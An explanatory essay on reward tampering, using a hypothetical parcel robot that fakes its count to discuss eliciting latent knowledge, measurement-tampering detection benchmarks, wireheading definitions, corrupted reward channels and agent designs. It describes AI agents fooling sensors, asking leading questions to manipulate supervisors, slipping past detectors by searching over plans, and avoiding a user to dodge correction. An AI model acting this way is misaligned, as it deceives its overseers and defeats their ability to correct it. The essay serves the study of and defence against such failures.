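A person could see both the face and the word in HappyFaces, or both the coin and the wall in CoinRun, and say which one mattered. Tampering is harder to check because people see only what the sensors show. If the parcel robot fools every sensor, a shift with no parcels sorted looks exactly like a good one, and nobody can label it correctly. Researchers have built tests for this situation, and ACE does well on part of one of them.

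### The diamond and the reporter

The standard illustration comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video this model rates highest. Those actions might protect the diamond, but they might also swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that if tampering is easier than achieving the goal, a powerful system that plans this way may find creative ways to tamper instead.

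Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding more cameras. More cameras might help, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool them all, and it seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to guard against the AI that is supposed to protect the diamond. They would rather get the information from the predictor. If it correctly predicts that a hacked camera will go on showing a diamond, its calculations must represent the hack somewhere.

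They therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions.

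Suppose the parcel firm trains a reporter to say how many parcels the robot has sorted:

| What the robot does | Count | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts parcels | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Presses the button unseen | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Presses it in front of a supervisor | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the human simulator differs from the signal reading. If the firm includes some obvious tampering in the training data, it rules out a reporter that just repeats the count. The translator and the simulator still agree on every example that a person can label, so they have the same training loss. If supervisors misjudge 1 shift in 100, training then favours the simulator, which reproduces their errors, and penalises the translator for being right.

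The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. Two worlds can produce identical camera footage even if the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, but the translator can give different ones. A reporter could also earn this reward by responding to some irrelevant difference between the worlds, much as two heads of an image classifier can disagree about the wrong feature.

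### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests a narrower version of this problem. Several measurements stand in for one yes-or-no outcome, as if the parcel firm had added a scale under the bin and a camera above it. The measurements always match the outcome on a trusted set of examples, which are simple enough for people to understand, but sometimes don't on a larger untrusted set. The task is to tell real positives from fake positives. Every measurement is positive in both, but the outcome happened only in the real ones.

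In the first of the four datasets, each example is a short Python program in which the vault is a list containing a diamond. A "protector" takes one to four actions and a "robber" takes three to five. The program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the vault's functions so that the shine measurement matches a diamond's and the description contains "Diamond". The robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock.

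Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates for these actions, none of which leads to successful tampering, and 76 hard ones. The 5,000 trusted programs use only easy templates, while the 20,000 untrusted programs use both kinds. Of the untrusted programs, 10% are fake positives, 40% are real positives, 35% are negative on every measurement and 15% have mixed measurements.

A detector may use all the examples and measurements, and the fact that the trusted measurements are reliable, but it is not given the true outcome of any untrusted example. It starts from a language model that has learned to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones. Roger and colleagues hoped that such a model would have to infer what happened to the diamond before it could predict the measurements.

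The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table also gives the AUROC of the starting model's predictions of individual measurements:

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Model's predictions | Best detectors in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, printed description | 0.97 | Much better than the baselines |
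| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | Three checks by an auditor | 0.92 | Better than the baselines, far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features an edit should add if it does | 0.84 | Better than the baselines, well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | 0.77 | No better than the baselines |

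The ceiling is the score of a detector trained on the true outcomes. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method came close to this ceiling on the diamond programs, and in another that four did. Across the datasets, detection was worse where the starting model was worse at predicting the measurements. We would expect this if detectors can only use what the model already represents, but the four datasets differ in too many other ways to establish that.

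### Clues from failed tampering

One baseline was to train a detector on the trusted examples and rely on it to generalize. On the stories, some of these detectors scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. The features they had learned from the simple stories were correlated with the wrong label in the complicated ones.

The most successful method looked for failed attempts at tampering. Suppose the parcel robot presses the button but forgets about the scale. The counter then shows 100 while the scale shows an empty bin, which never happens when the robot sorts honestly. The firm can collect such shifts without knowing how many parcels the robot sorted. It trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish them from trusted shifts, then applies the probe to shifts in which all the sensors agree. If the model's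 internal activity when it fools all three sensors is similar to its activity when it fools one, the probe will flag the shift. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the work, reports only that this "sometimes generalizes".

The method relies on inconsistent measurements being a sign of tampering. In the function dataset they aren't, because a function with an unintentional bug can also pass some tests and fail others. The text dataset has the same weakness. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the poor results on these two datasets came from the methods or from the datasets' lack of realism. The parcel firm would face the same difficulty with a robot that always fooled either every sensor or none.

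Another approach is to examine why the measurements agree. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason the diamond appears safe in untampered cases, then testing whether that reason still applies to a new one. In the warehouse, the counter, scale and camera normally agree because parcels have landed in the bin, but after successful tampering they agree because the robot made them agree. Roger and colleagues tried a crude version, in which they trained the model's overall prediction after removing untrusted examples with any negative measurement. They hoped that the model would then base this prediction on the outcome and ignore signs of tampering, but the method performed poorly on the stories.

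The benchmark also forbids asking a chat model a direct question about the outcome, which would have solved at least some of the datasets. In the stories, GPT-4's answer to such a question is the ground truth. Roger and colleagues excluded this method because they care about cases in which a model can extract more from the evidence than any person can. In those cases, they expect a question to elicit what people would think, which is the human simulator's answer. The restriction makes sense, but the datasets only imitate such cases, because people or GPT-4 could determine the outcome in all of them.

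### ACE without the sensor readings

Daniels and colleagues tested their method, ACE, on the diamond programs and the stories. ACE trains two heads to disagree on some of the unlabelled data. Both heads learned from the trusted labels. ACE treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled and ignored their measurements, so it couldn't use contradictions between sensors. If ACE worked, one head would predict whether the measurements were all positive and the other would predict the outcome.

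They required the two heads to disagree in only one direction. In these datasets, the measurements can be positive when the diamond is gone, but they are almost never negative when it is safe. So when the heads disagree, the one that answers "no" must be the one about the diamond, and nobody has to pick between them afterwards. The parcel firm could do the same only if it knew that its counter never reads low, and an unplugged cable would make it read low. Choosing the direction takes outside knowledge of how a channel fails, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved that reward data can't supply.

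The probe for evidence of tampering remained the best method, with average scores of 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 1% of the probe on the diamond programs. On the stories it also scored below the probe, but well above the baselines. DivDis, which trains two heads to make independent predictions, beat the baselines on both datasets but scored below ACE, especially on the stories. Roger and colleagues had reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the probe. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the starting model explain the higher scores, and caution against comparing scores between the two papers.

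For anyone worried about tampering, this result is better than those from the image tests. The two concepts here are an outcome and its measurements, and ACE separated them fairly well without any labelled example in which they differed. Some features of the test made this easier, though. Daniels and colleagues set ACE's lower bound on disagreement at 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives. On images, ACE had worked best when its bound was close to the true rate, which the parcel firm wouldn't know. Daniels and colleagues also say the benchmark requires detectors to use the model that predicts measurements, and that model has learned from the untrusted readings. ACE's own training didn't use those readings, but the network it started from may have been trained on them.

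Daniels and colleagues also point out that the untrusted examples are all harder than the trusted ones, whether or not they contain tampering. Two heads might therefore disagree about an example only because it is difficult. They suggest combining ACE with methods that make a network represent trusted and untrusted examples more similarly.

They also suggest that ACE could help against an agent too sophisticated to leave traces of failed tampering, which would be an advantage over the probe, since the probe depends on such traces. But they tested ACE on the two datasets that contain these traces, and not on the text and function datasets, which lack them and would have been the natural place to test for this advantage.

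### When something else stands out more than the truth

ACE requires the outcome to be a feature that the network can easily learn. Research on getting true answers from language models without reliable labels suggests this is a serious limitation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task designed to make its own method fail. The task was to pick the better of two poems, where a hidden rule defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was unrelated to the model's concept of a good poem.

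Truth is a less arbitrary concept, but methods meant to find it can still pick out a more prominent one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested a range of methods on political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When asked for accuracy, nearly all the methods produced answers that matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. Combining many predictors, in the hope that one had found the right concept, helped only in some cases.

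They also tested what happens when bad examples are rare, as tampering usually would be. The task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The parcel robot is in roughly this position before it reaches the button, because its records are 100% honest. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, since nobody has the true labels that would reveal them.

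A different response to the human simulator is to tell a model who is judging it. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, gave a language model simple addition problems with a user's proposed answer and asked whether the answer was right. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale where a higher score meant more reward for agreeing with the user. Scores ran from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, and the researchers then tested the model with a score of 0. It agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the model learned to use the description in six of them.

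The reward formula limits what we can conclude from this about the diamond. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1, while accepting it earned the suggestibility score, so the truth earned more than flattery whenever that score was below 1. The model could therefore learn the trend from cases in which the true answer differed from the one that would win approval, and extend it a little further. A reporter for the vault would have no such cases, because its human judges can't label tampering that they can't see.

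Roger and colleagues withhold labels that identify tampering, so their problem is harder than that of developers who have them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), for example, trains probes on responses that an automatic verifier has marked as reward hacking or not, including responses from models that had already learned to hack.

### From a detector to a goal

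A detector for the parcel robot would show that the robot's model of the world contains information about parcels, but the robot could have that information and still pursue a high count. A robot that plans to fool the counter, the scale and the camera needs to track the difference between the parcels and what those instruments show. ACE's success on the diamond programs is therefore evidence that the world-state reading can be recovered as a candidate, but not that any agent has adopted it. The benchmark has no agent. Its examples are fixed texts, and a detector's verdict doesn't affect what happens in them.

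To try to close this gap, the firm could have the robot plan with the head that tracks parcels, as the CoinRun researchers did with the coin. Or it could keep the count as the reward and cancel it whenever the detector flags a shift. The robot would then get no reward for a flagged press, but "sort parcels" and "get a high count without a flag" would both fit its new training.

Either way, the robot would be searching for plans that score well on the detector. Roger and colleagues did not test against this kind of search, which they name as a limitation. Suppose the detector misses 2% of tampering plans and its errors are independent. A robot that considers 200 such plans has a 98% chance of finding at least one that the detector misses, and if the predicted count for that plan is 100, the robot will prefer it to sorting. A detector that looks nearly perfect on randomly chosen examples can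 therefore fail against a planner.

The search would also remove evidence that the best detector needs. A robot that loses reward for inconsistent readings has a reason to stop producing them, so the firm's records would eventually contain honest shifts and completely successful tampering, but few cases of partial tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering by hand. Alternatively, developers could train a version of the agent to tamper in a safer environment, with a smaller penalty for inconsistent measurements, and train the detector on its failed attempts.

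## What picks one reading over the other

Suppose the parcel robot has both candidate readings, R_signal and R_world, and can reach the button. Its training records don't favour either. The choice between them could depend on the robot's prior, people, a rule for acting under uncertainty, evidence that bypasses the counter, or the robot's designers. Each of these can make the robot sort parcels, but several would make it press the button instead if the numbers changed slightly.

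### Simplicity

Armstrong's post *Reward splintering for AI design* scores each candidate reward function by how closely it matches the labelled data and how simple it is to express. R_signal and R_world both match the data perfectly, so only simplicity can separate them.

The task is the simpler reading for an agent like Cohen's chess program, whose model of the world contains only the game. The signal may be simpler once the model includes counters and cables, because "the number on the counter" is a short description, while "parcels sorted" has to cover torn parcels and parcels that bounce out of the bin.

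Even when R_world is simpler, the robot may still press. If each extra bit of description halves a candidate's weight, and the robot maximises the weighted average, R_world needs a bigger lead as the button becomes more powerful:

| Count after a press | Bits by which R_world must be simpler |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 10.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.9 |

Each extra digit on the counter's display adds about 3.3 bits to the lead R_world needs. The firm could add a digit without changing how complicated parcels are.

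In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that he is "not counting on complexity costs to be the things that save us". He relies more on what people's values are like, including their meta-preferences, which are preferences about what their own preferences should be. He suggests penalizing each candidate for complexity, for reversing itself without a reason, and for conflicting with estimated meta-preferences, then choosing the candidate with the lowest total penalty. Most firms would object to a goal that could be met by deceiving them about their own output, so R_signal would be penalized for conflicting with their meta-preferences even if it were simpler. But the robot would have to get the information behind that penalty from people.

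### Answers from people

The firm could tell the robot which reading it meant. *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends asking the question that best separates candidates that fit the data well but are hard to maximise together. The robot would ask whether the firm wants a shift with a count of 100 and an empty bin. A supervisor would say no, and the robot would go back to sorting.

Armstrong nevertheless told AXRP that "ask the human" is a practical stopgap for current systems but ultimately won't work. His post explains that it fails because a capable AI can predict how people will answer differently worded questions. The robot could instead ask, "Do you want the highest total the counter can show?" A supervisor who had never thought about the test button would probably say yes. If the robot values a question by the reward it can earn under the resulting answer, it will ask this leading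 question, which is worth 100, rather than the honest one, which is worth 8. The robot will then have in effect chosen its own goal and got a person to approve it.

The post's first remedy is to give the AI examples of questions that people have labelled as manipulative or honest, so that it can prefer questions like the honest ones. The AI can also propose questions for people to label, although it has to do this honestly too. Eventually, a powerful enough AI could get any answer it liked by asking questions that pass every test of honesty people have taught it. Armstrong thinks people then have nothing left to teach it, and it must extend its values by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution. A commenter suggested an earlier safeguard, in which the part of the system that chooses questions doesn't share the desires that guide its other decisions.

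A robot with a proper probability distribution over its possible goals would gain nothing from asking a leading question, because the supervisor would say yes under either reading and the answer would carry no information. If the robot starts at 19 to 1 in favour of R_world, it stays there, and a press is still worth 5 against 8 for sorting. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, writes that agents with distributions over utility functions allow a full solution to this kind of manipulation, but that nobody yet knows of general agents with these features.

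Such an agent also needs to know how people's answers depend on what they want. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this from its own data, because it never observes the true goal. The designers have to specify this relationship, and a specification based on sensible human behaviour won't describe answers that the agent has manipulated.

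The same paper describes an alternative that avoids this specification. The agent pursues the reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The parcel robot might have to predict what the firm would have told it if it had spent the week parked at its charging dock. A leading question can't affect that prediction. But the designers must choose the safe policy, and the robot may ignore a genuine correction that the firm would never have made to a parked robot.

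Honest answers can also mislead an AI that learns a reward function from human choices, because people often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for health reasons, but the choice alone looks the same as a fondness for vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under a plausible model of human choice, a standard learning method applied to comparisons of single steps recovers how promising each state is instead of how good it is in itself.

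Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. The first gives a reward of 0 and is slow to leave, the second gives a reward of −1 per step, and the third gives a large reward M before returning the agent to the first. The second state is worth visiting only to reach the third. Suppose M is 100, the agent needs 1,000 steps on average to leave the first state, and the learned reward function wrongly gives the second state a reward of 5. Staying in the second state then appears to earn 5 per step, while going round the loop appears to earn about 0.1 per step. The agent therefore stays in the second state forever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly confusing means with ends has this effect when M is large enough and the first state is slow enough to leave.

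The parcel firm's supervisors have similar reasons to care about the count. Customers may pay by the count, so a supervisor comparing two shifts could prefer the one with the higher count even when the bins look the same. If the learned reward function puts a tenth of its weight on the count, pressing is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and sorting is worth 8, so the robot would still press even though the supervisors had answered every question truthfully.

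### Counts marked as invalid

The firm could also show the robot examples of tampering and mark them as wrong. In the Hear This Idea interview, a host suggests putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen asks how the agent would receive this message. If the designers press a button whenever a reward is invalid, the proximal model can become "reward is the number the camera sees, unless the button is pressed". It can predict any reward for the exceptions, because the agent receives none.

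In the warehouse, a supervisor could have a void switch that cancels a count. The robot presses the test button several times in training, and the supervisor cancels the count each time:

| Candidate | Sorting | Pressing, count cancelled | Pressing, nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_world | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| R_signal | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| The count, unless cancelled | 8 | 0 | 100 |

The examples rule out the original R_signal, but the version with an exception fits them all. It still differs from R_world in the last column, where the robot presses the button in secret.

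Cohen acknowledges that the exception makes the proximal model somewhat more complex while the distal model stays the same. He thinks designers might be able to increase this difference in complexity until the agent doesn't consider the proximal model, and would like people to investigate this. Suppose R_signal starts out 3 bits simpler than R_world and the exception adds 10 bits. R_world is then 7 bits simpler, so the odds are 128 to 1 in its favour. A secret press is worth 100/129, or about 0.8, so the robot sorts. If the exception adds only 4 bits, the odds are 2 to 1 and a secret press is worth about 33.

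More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because one exception covers a thousand cancelled counts as easily as three. The firm would need to reject tampering in ways that have no short common description. It could use a switch, a letter and a phone call, but a robot that understands people could cover all three with "unless someone objects". The exception stops getting longer once the robot has a concept of objection, which a robot working among people is likely to need anyway.

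### Cautious mixtures

The robot might not have to choose a reading if it could find a plan that does reasonably well on both. Armstrong thinks this is possible mainly because people's preferences tend to have diminishing returns. He told AXRP that most people have no defined answer to how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but that few of the answers they might give lead to a world without art or a world without people.

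The result depends on how the robot combines the readings. The table gives each plan's score when both readings have equal weight. In the last column, the robot sorts all 8 parcels and presses the button at the end of the shift.

| Rule | Sort | Press | Sort, then press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 50 | 54 |
| Sum of logarithms | 4.16 | minus infinity | 6.68 |
| Sum of logarithms, adding 1 to each score first | 4.39 | 4.62 | 6.81 |
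| Worst case | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the robot can only sort or press, the average favours pressing, since a large number on one reading outweighs everything on the other. The sum of logarithms, which Armstrong offers as a placeholder for a cautious rule, favours sorting. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so no count can make up for an empty bin.

This protection is fragile. A programmer who wanted to avoid infinities might add 1 to each score before taking logarithms, and the robot would then press the button. Any added number above about 0.76 has this effect. One stray parcel in the bin would also make the robot press the button, even with the original formula. With 1 parcel sorted and a count of 100, pressing scores 4.61 and sorting scores 4.16.

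The choice also depends on the units of each reading. If the firm divides each reading by the highest score the robot could get on it from sorting or pressing alone, sorting scores 0.08 on R_signal and 1 on R_world, while pressing scores 1 and 0. Sorting then averages 0.54 and pressing 0.50, so the robot sorts. The firm can't learn from the robot's experience whether one unit of count should matter as much as one parcel when the two readings differ.

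The worst-case rule scores a plan by the lowest value any candidate gives it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this rule and explain a difficulty with it in an appendix. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which plan is best under that function alone, but it can change which plan has the best worst case. For the parcel robot, the choice depends on which kind of shift counts as zero on both readings:

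| What counts as zero | Worst case for sorting | Worst case for pressing | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idle shift | 8 | 0 | Sort |
| A shift of sorting | 0 | −8 | Sort |
| A shift of pressing | −92 | 0 | Press |

In the last row, sorting scores 92 less than pressing under R_signal, and the rule uses only that loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several zero points and got the best results with the average of what the agent would have experienced in training. For the parcel robot, this is the second row. They expect the right zero point to vary with the situation.

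*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the remaining candidates. Sorting meets this criterion because it is worth 8 on both readings. Standing idle also meets it because it is worth 0 on both, so the robot needs more than low variation to choose an action.

Unusual candidates are a further problem for the worst-case rule. Suppose the robot's list includes "sort parcels until the button is within reach, then avoid sorting them", which gives −1 for every parcel sorted at the new station. Sorting now has a worst case of −8, so the rule ranks pressing the button or standing idle above it. Armstrong expects such oddities to cancel out in an average, because for each candidate that suddenly stops assigning value to something, another suddenly doubles its value. They don't cancel in a worst case, because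 a single bad candidate can determine it. Replacing an average with a worst case therefore lets the robot cope with enormous counts but makes it vulnerable to strange candidates.

*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests starting with an overcautious rule such as a smooth minimum, which stays close to the worst case but gives the better scores some influence. As the AI learns how easily a missing detail can ruin something people value, it could replace that rule with one of its own. To detect when caution is necessary, the post proposes that the AI compare the best score it could get from a mixture of candidates with the average score it would get if it knew the right candidate and maximised that. For the parcel robot at 19 to 1 in favour of R_world, the gap is 4.6, the same as the value of a truthful answer.

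If the robot has time to do both, sorting and then pressing ties with sorting alone under the worst-case rule and beats it under every other rule in the table. The firm gets its 8 parcels and a false count, which is a nuisance but not a disaster. Armstrong similarly says on AXRP that an AI's goal of making paperclips is easy to combine with human flourishing, since the world can contain plenty of both. R_signal and R_world conflict only when tampering uses time, energy or materials that the task needs.

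In Cohen's argument it does, because the agent can always spend more energy on protecting its camera. For a smaller example, suppose the robot has to hold the button down, and holding it for a full shift adds 100 to the count. Under the average, the robot holds the button for the whole shift. Under the sum of logarithms, it sorts for 54% of the shift and holds the button for the rest, which gives 4.3 parcels and a count of 50. Under the worst-case rule, it sorts for the whole shift, because the number of parcels is the lower score whenever it spends time on the button, and more sorting raises that number. The logarithmic rule looked safe when the robot had to choose between sorting and pressing, but it gives almost half the shift to tampering when the robot can divide its time. A more powerful button would not push that share above half.

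### A formula for wireheading

Armstrong wants to remove R_signal from the list before any mixing starts. In the AXRP interview, he hopes to define wireheading without knowing much about anyone's values. An agent that takes over the measurement of its reward affects a small, simple part of the universe, while the real reward function concerns a much larger part. He gives 40% odds that a formula can express this difference clearly enough for an AI to set wireheading aside. If he finds one, he will add it to his definition of value extrapolation by hand. He accepts that this would build in his own judgement that wireheading is bad, and sees nothing wrong with that if it works.

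His earlier post, *Defining AI wireheading*, attempts a definition in words. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal G, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure G, so that the channel no longer measures it. The main example is an AI tasked with raising air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who report the pressure, or builds a small pressurised dome around every barometer. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is terrible but is not wireheading, because the AI has raised the air pressure on the same scale as the intended goal.

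The boundary is blurry because the domes could grow and merge until one of them covered the planet. A commenter objected that this doesn't create a continuous range of cases in practice, since no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. Another unclear case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent circled endlessly to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because hitting targets is a large part of that small world. The same trick in a rich city-building game would look much more like wireheading.

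The definition classifies the parcel robot correctly. The counter is a narrow channel, and pressing its button stops it from measuring parcels. Sorting only light envelopes is a different failure, because the count remains accurate. However, the definition takes G as given. If the firm had used the robot to test counters, pressing the button would be its task, and the post stresses that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". The robot therefore can't use the definition to find out whether G is parcels or the count.

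A formula of the kind Armstrong hopes for would have to use size alone, perhaps by rejecting any candidate that depends on a much smaller part of the world than its rivals. This rule would give the right answer in the warehouse, where R_signal depends on one number in a counter and R_world on a floor full of parcels, but not in the Alignment Research Center's vault, where the goal is a single diamond and the measurements come from a building full of sensors. Armstrong's 40% may be reasonable for a formula that covers many ordinary cases, but it seems high for one that designers could use without checking whether their own goal depends on only a small part of the world.

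Armstrong's experiment with the immobile agent included a more practical version of this idea. The researchers would look at the wireheaded candidates the agent generated, identify what they had in common, and see whether the agent could explicitly avoid it. This might produce a useful filter without a general formula, though people would have to recognise the wireheaded candidates first.

### Reports from outside the channel

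The robot can't learn whether a press is worth anything by taking more readings from the counter. The No Free Lunch theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt and colleagues, implies that the robot needs some outside limit on how the counter can fail.

Everitt and colleagues consider worlds in which only a few states are corrupt, many states have high true reward, and the agent can move around freely and never gets stuck. They prove that in some of these worlds, an ordinary reward maximiser and a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can both still lose nearly all the reward they could have earned. The Bayesian agent comes to associate one particular observed value with high true reward, and that value may occur in a corrupt state. Treating the signal as evidence is therefore not enough if the agent has no way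 to check it.

The underlying problem is that an ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the state inflates its own reward, nothing ever contradicts it. The paper's solution is to let the agent learn about one state while it is in another, which it calls decoupled reinforcement learning. The parcel robot could receive reports about both sorting and pressing wherever it was. Using 1 for good and 0 for bad, suppose it receives these:

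| Where the robot is | Report on sorting | Report on pressing |
|---|---|---|
| At the belt, sorting | 1 | 0 |
| At the counter, pressing | 1 | 1 |
| At the charging dock | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the robot knows that at most one location gives false reports. If pressing were good, both the belt and the dock would be giving false reports, so pressing must be bad and the counter must be the corrupt location. With only the belt and the counter, the robot couldn't have decided between them. In general, if up to q locations can be corrupt, each state needs reports from more than 2q locations, or from one location that the designers have made safe. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under either condition, the Bayesian agent's average loss falls to zero with enough time.

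The paper suggests several sources for such reports. Stories can describe almost any situation and reach an agent almost anywhere. A person can evaluate a recording of a robot's shift after the robot has returned to a secure laboratory. People's actions are a less reliable source because they mainly provide information about situations close to the current one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent misreads a person's actions in a single corrupt state, gets no evidence from outside it, and stays there forever.

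This is the most promising way to choose between the readings, because it supplies information that the training records lack. But it depends on how many sources can fail and whether they fail separately, and the robot can't check either for itself. The theorem suits a fault that depends on where the robot is, such as water in a sensor. It is less suitable when one mistaken supervisor writes all the reports, or when the robot can reach every channel that carries them, because corrupt reports that agree would look the same as honest ones.

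When an agent can't get enough independent reports, the paper suggests having it quantilise, which means picking at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold instead of always going to the highest. The researchers tested this in a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and some goal tiles worth 0.9. A standard learning algorithm had an average observed reward of 0.924 but an average true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent had a similar observed average and a true average of 0.765.

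The parcel robot might know 24 ways of sorting that give a count of at least 8, plus the button. If it picked one of these 25 options at random, it would press the button only 4% of the time. It could usually avoid tampering without deciding which reading was right, as long as honest ways of getting a high count greatly outnumbered dishonest ones. But a more inventive robot that knew the same 24 ways of sorting and 200 ways to tamper would tamper 89% of the time.

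### Remedies built into the agent

Designers can also build an agent so that it gains nothing by tampering. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then computes utility from the state of that model instead of directly from the observations. Hibbard was inspired by his dogs. When they are out of sight in the kitchen, he still cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from his beliefs about what they are doing.

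Hibbard demonstrates the idea with an agent that can see two of the three switches in its world and gets a utility of 1 whenever its own action matches the third. The switches follow a repeating pattern, but at each step one of them has a 1% chance of departing from it. The agent can also overwrite its observations, so an agent whose utility function was based on observations could give itself a perfect score. Hibbard proves that his agent does not tamper with its observations, because it needs accurate information about the visible switches to predict the hidden one. If it stopped looking for 50 steps, the chance that the pattern had held throughout would be only about 61%. In a completely predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern would not have this reason to keep looking.

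A parcel robot of this kind would know that a press sets the counter to 100 and leaves the bin empty. Its estimate of the parcels sorted would stay at 0, and so would its utility. But the designers have to define "parcels sorted" before the robot has learned its model, then hope that something in the model matches the definition. Hibbard suggests definitions made of text, images, sounds or tables, and assumes that some algorithm can match them to the model. If the firm supplied photographs of full bins, the closest match might be whatever the bin camera shows, and the robot would again be following a version of the signal reading. Hibbard acknowledges that his method is impossible for designers who know nothing about the environment. In a short later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he adds that the agent needs an accurate model, but that an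 agent without one has simpler problems, such as harming itself because it mistakes one object for another.

Another remedy is to have the agent judge future events by its present reward function. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards that it expects its future software to calculate, so it gains by rewriting that software. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that imagines each possible future and scores it with the function it has now:

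Ordinary agent: R(S_1; Θ_1) + R(S_2; Θ_2) + ...

Current-function agent, planning at time k: R(S_(k+1); Θ_k) + R(S_(k+2); Θ_k) + ...

S_t is the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t is the reward function running at that time. The second formula always uses Θ_k, so replacing the reward function later doesn't raise the score.

This protects the software but not the counter. Suppose the robot can spend a shift sorting, pressing the test button, or rewriting the software so that it reports a reward of 1,000:

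| How the robot evaluates plans | Sort | Press the button | Rewrite the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
| By its present function, applied to the count | 8 | 100 | 0 |
| By its present function, applied to its beliefs about parcels | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues recommend combining the two remedies, as in the last row. The part about beliefs comes from Hibbard's proposal. The reward function must then interpret the robot's beliefs correctly. One version of the robot's model might represent 90% confidence in a full bin as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained version represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would reward the second for the opposite of what the firm wanted.

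The designers also have to decide whether the agent should consider that its reward function may change. In the paper's gridworld example, the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. An agent that plans with its present function and foresees the effect of a correction avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores this effect doesn't avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. When the function is already good, however, the first design is useful because it protects the function from accidents. Both designs assume that changing the reward function has no other use, such as convincing others that the agent will cooperate with them.

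Everitt and colleagues say that their remedies leave open how to specify a good reward function, which for the parcel robot includes choosing between the two readings. If the robot's current reward function rewards the count, planning with that function preserves R_signal just as well as it would have preserved R_world.

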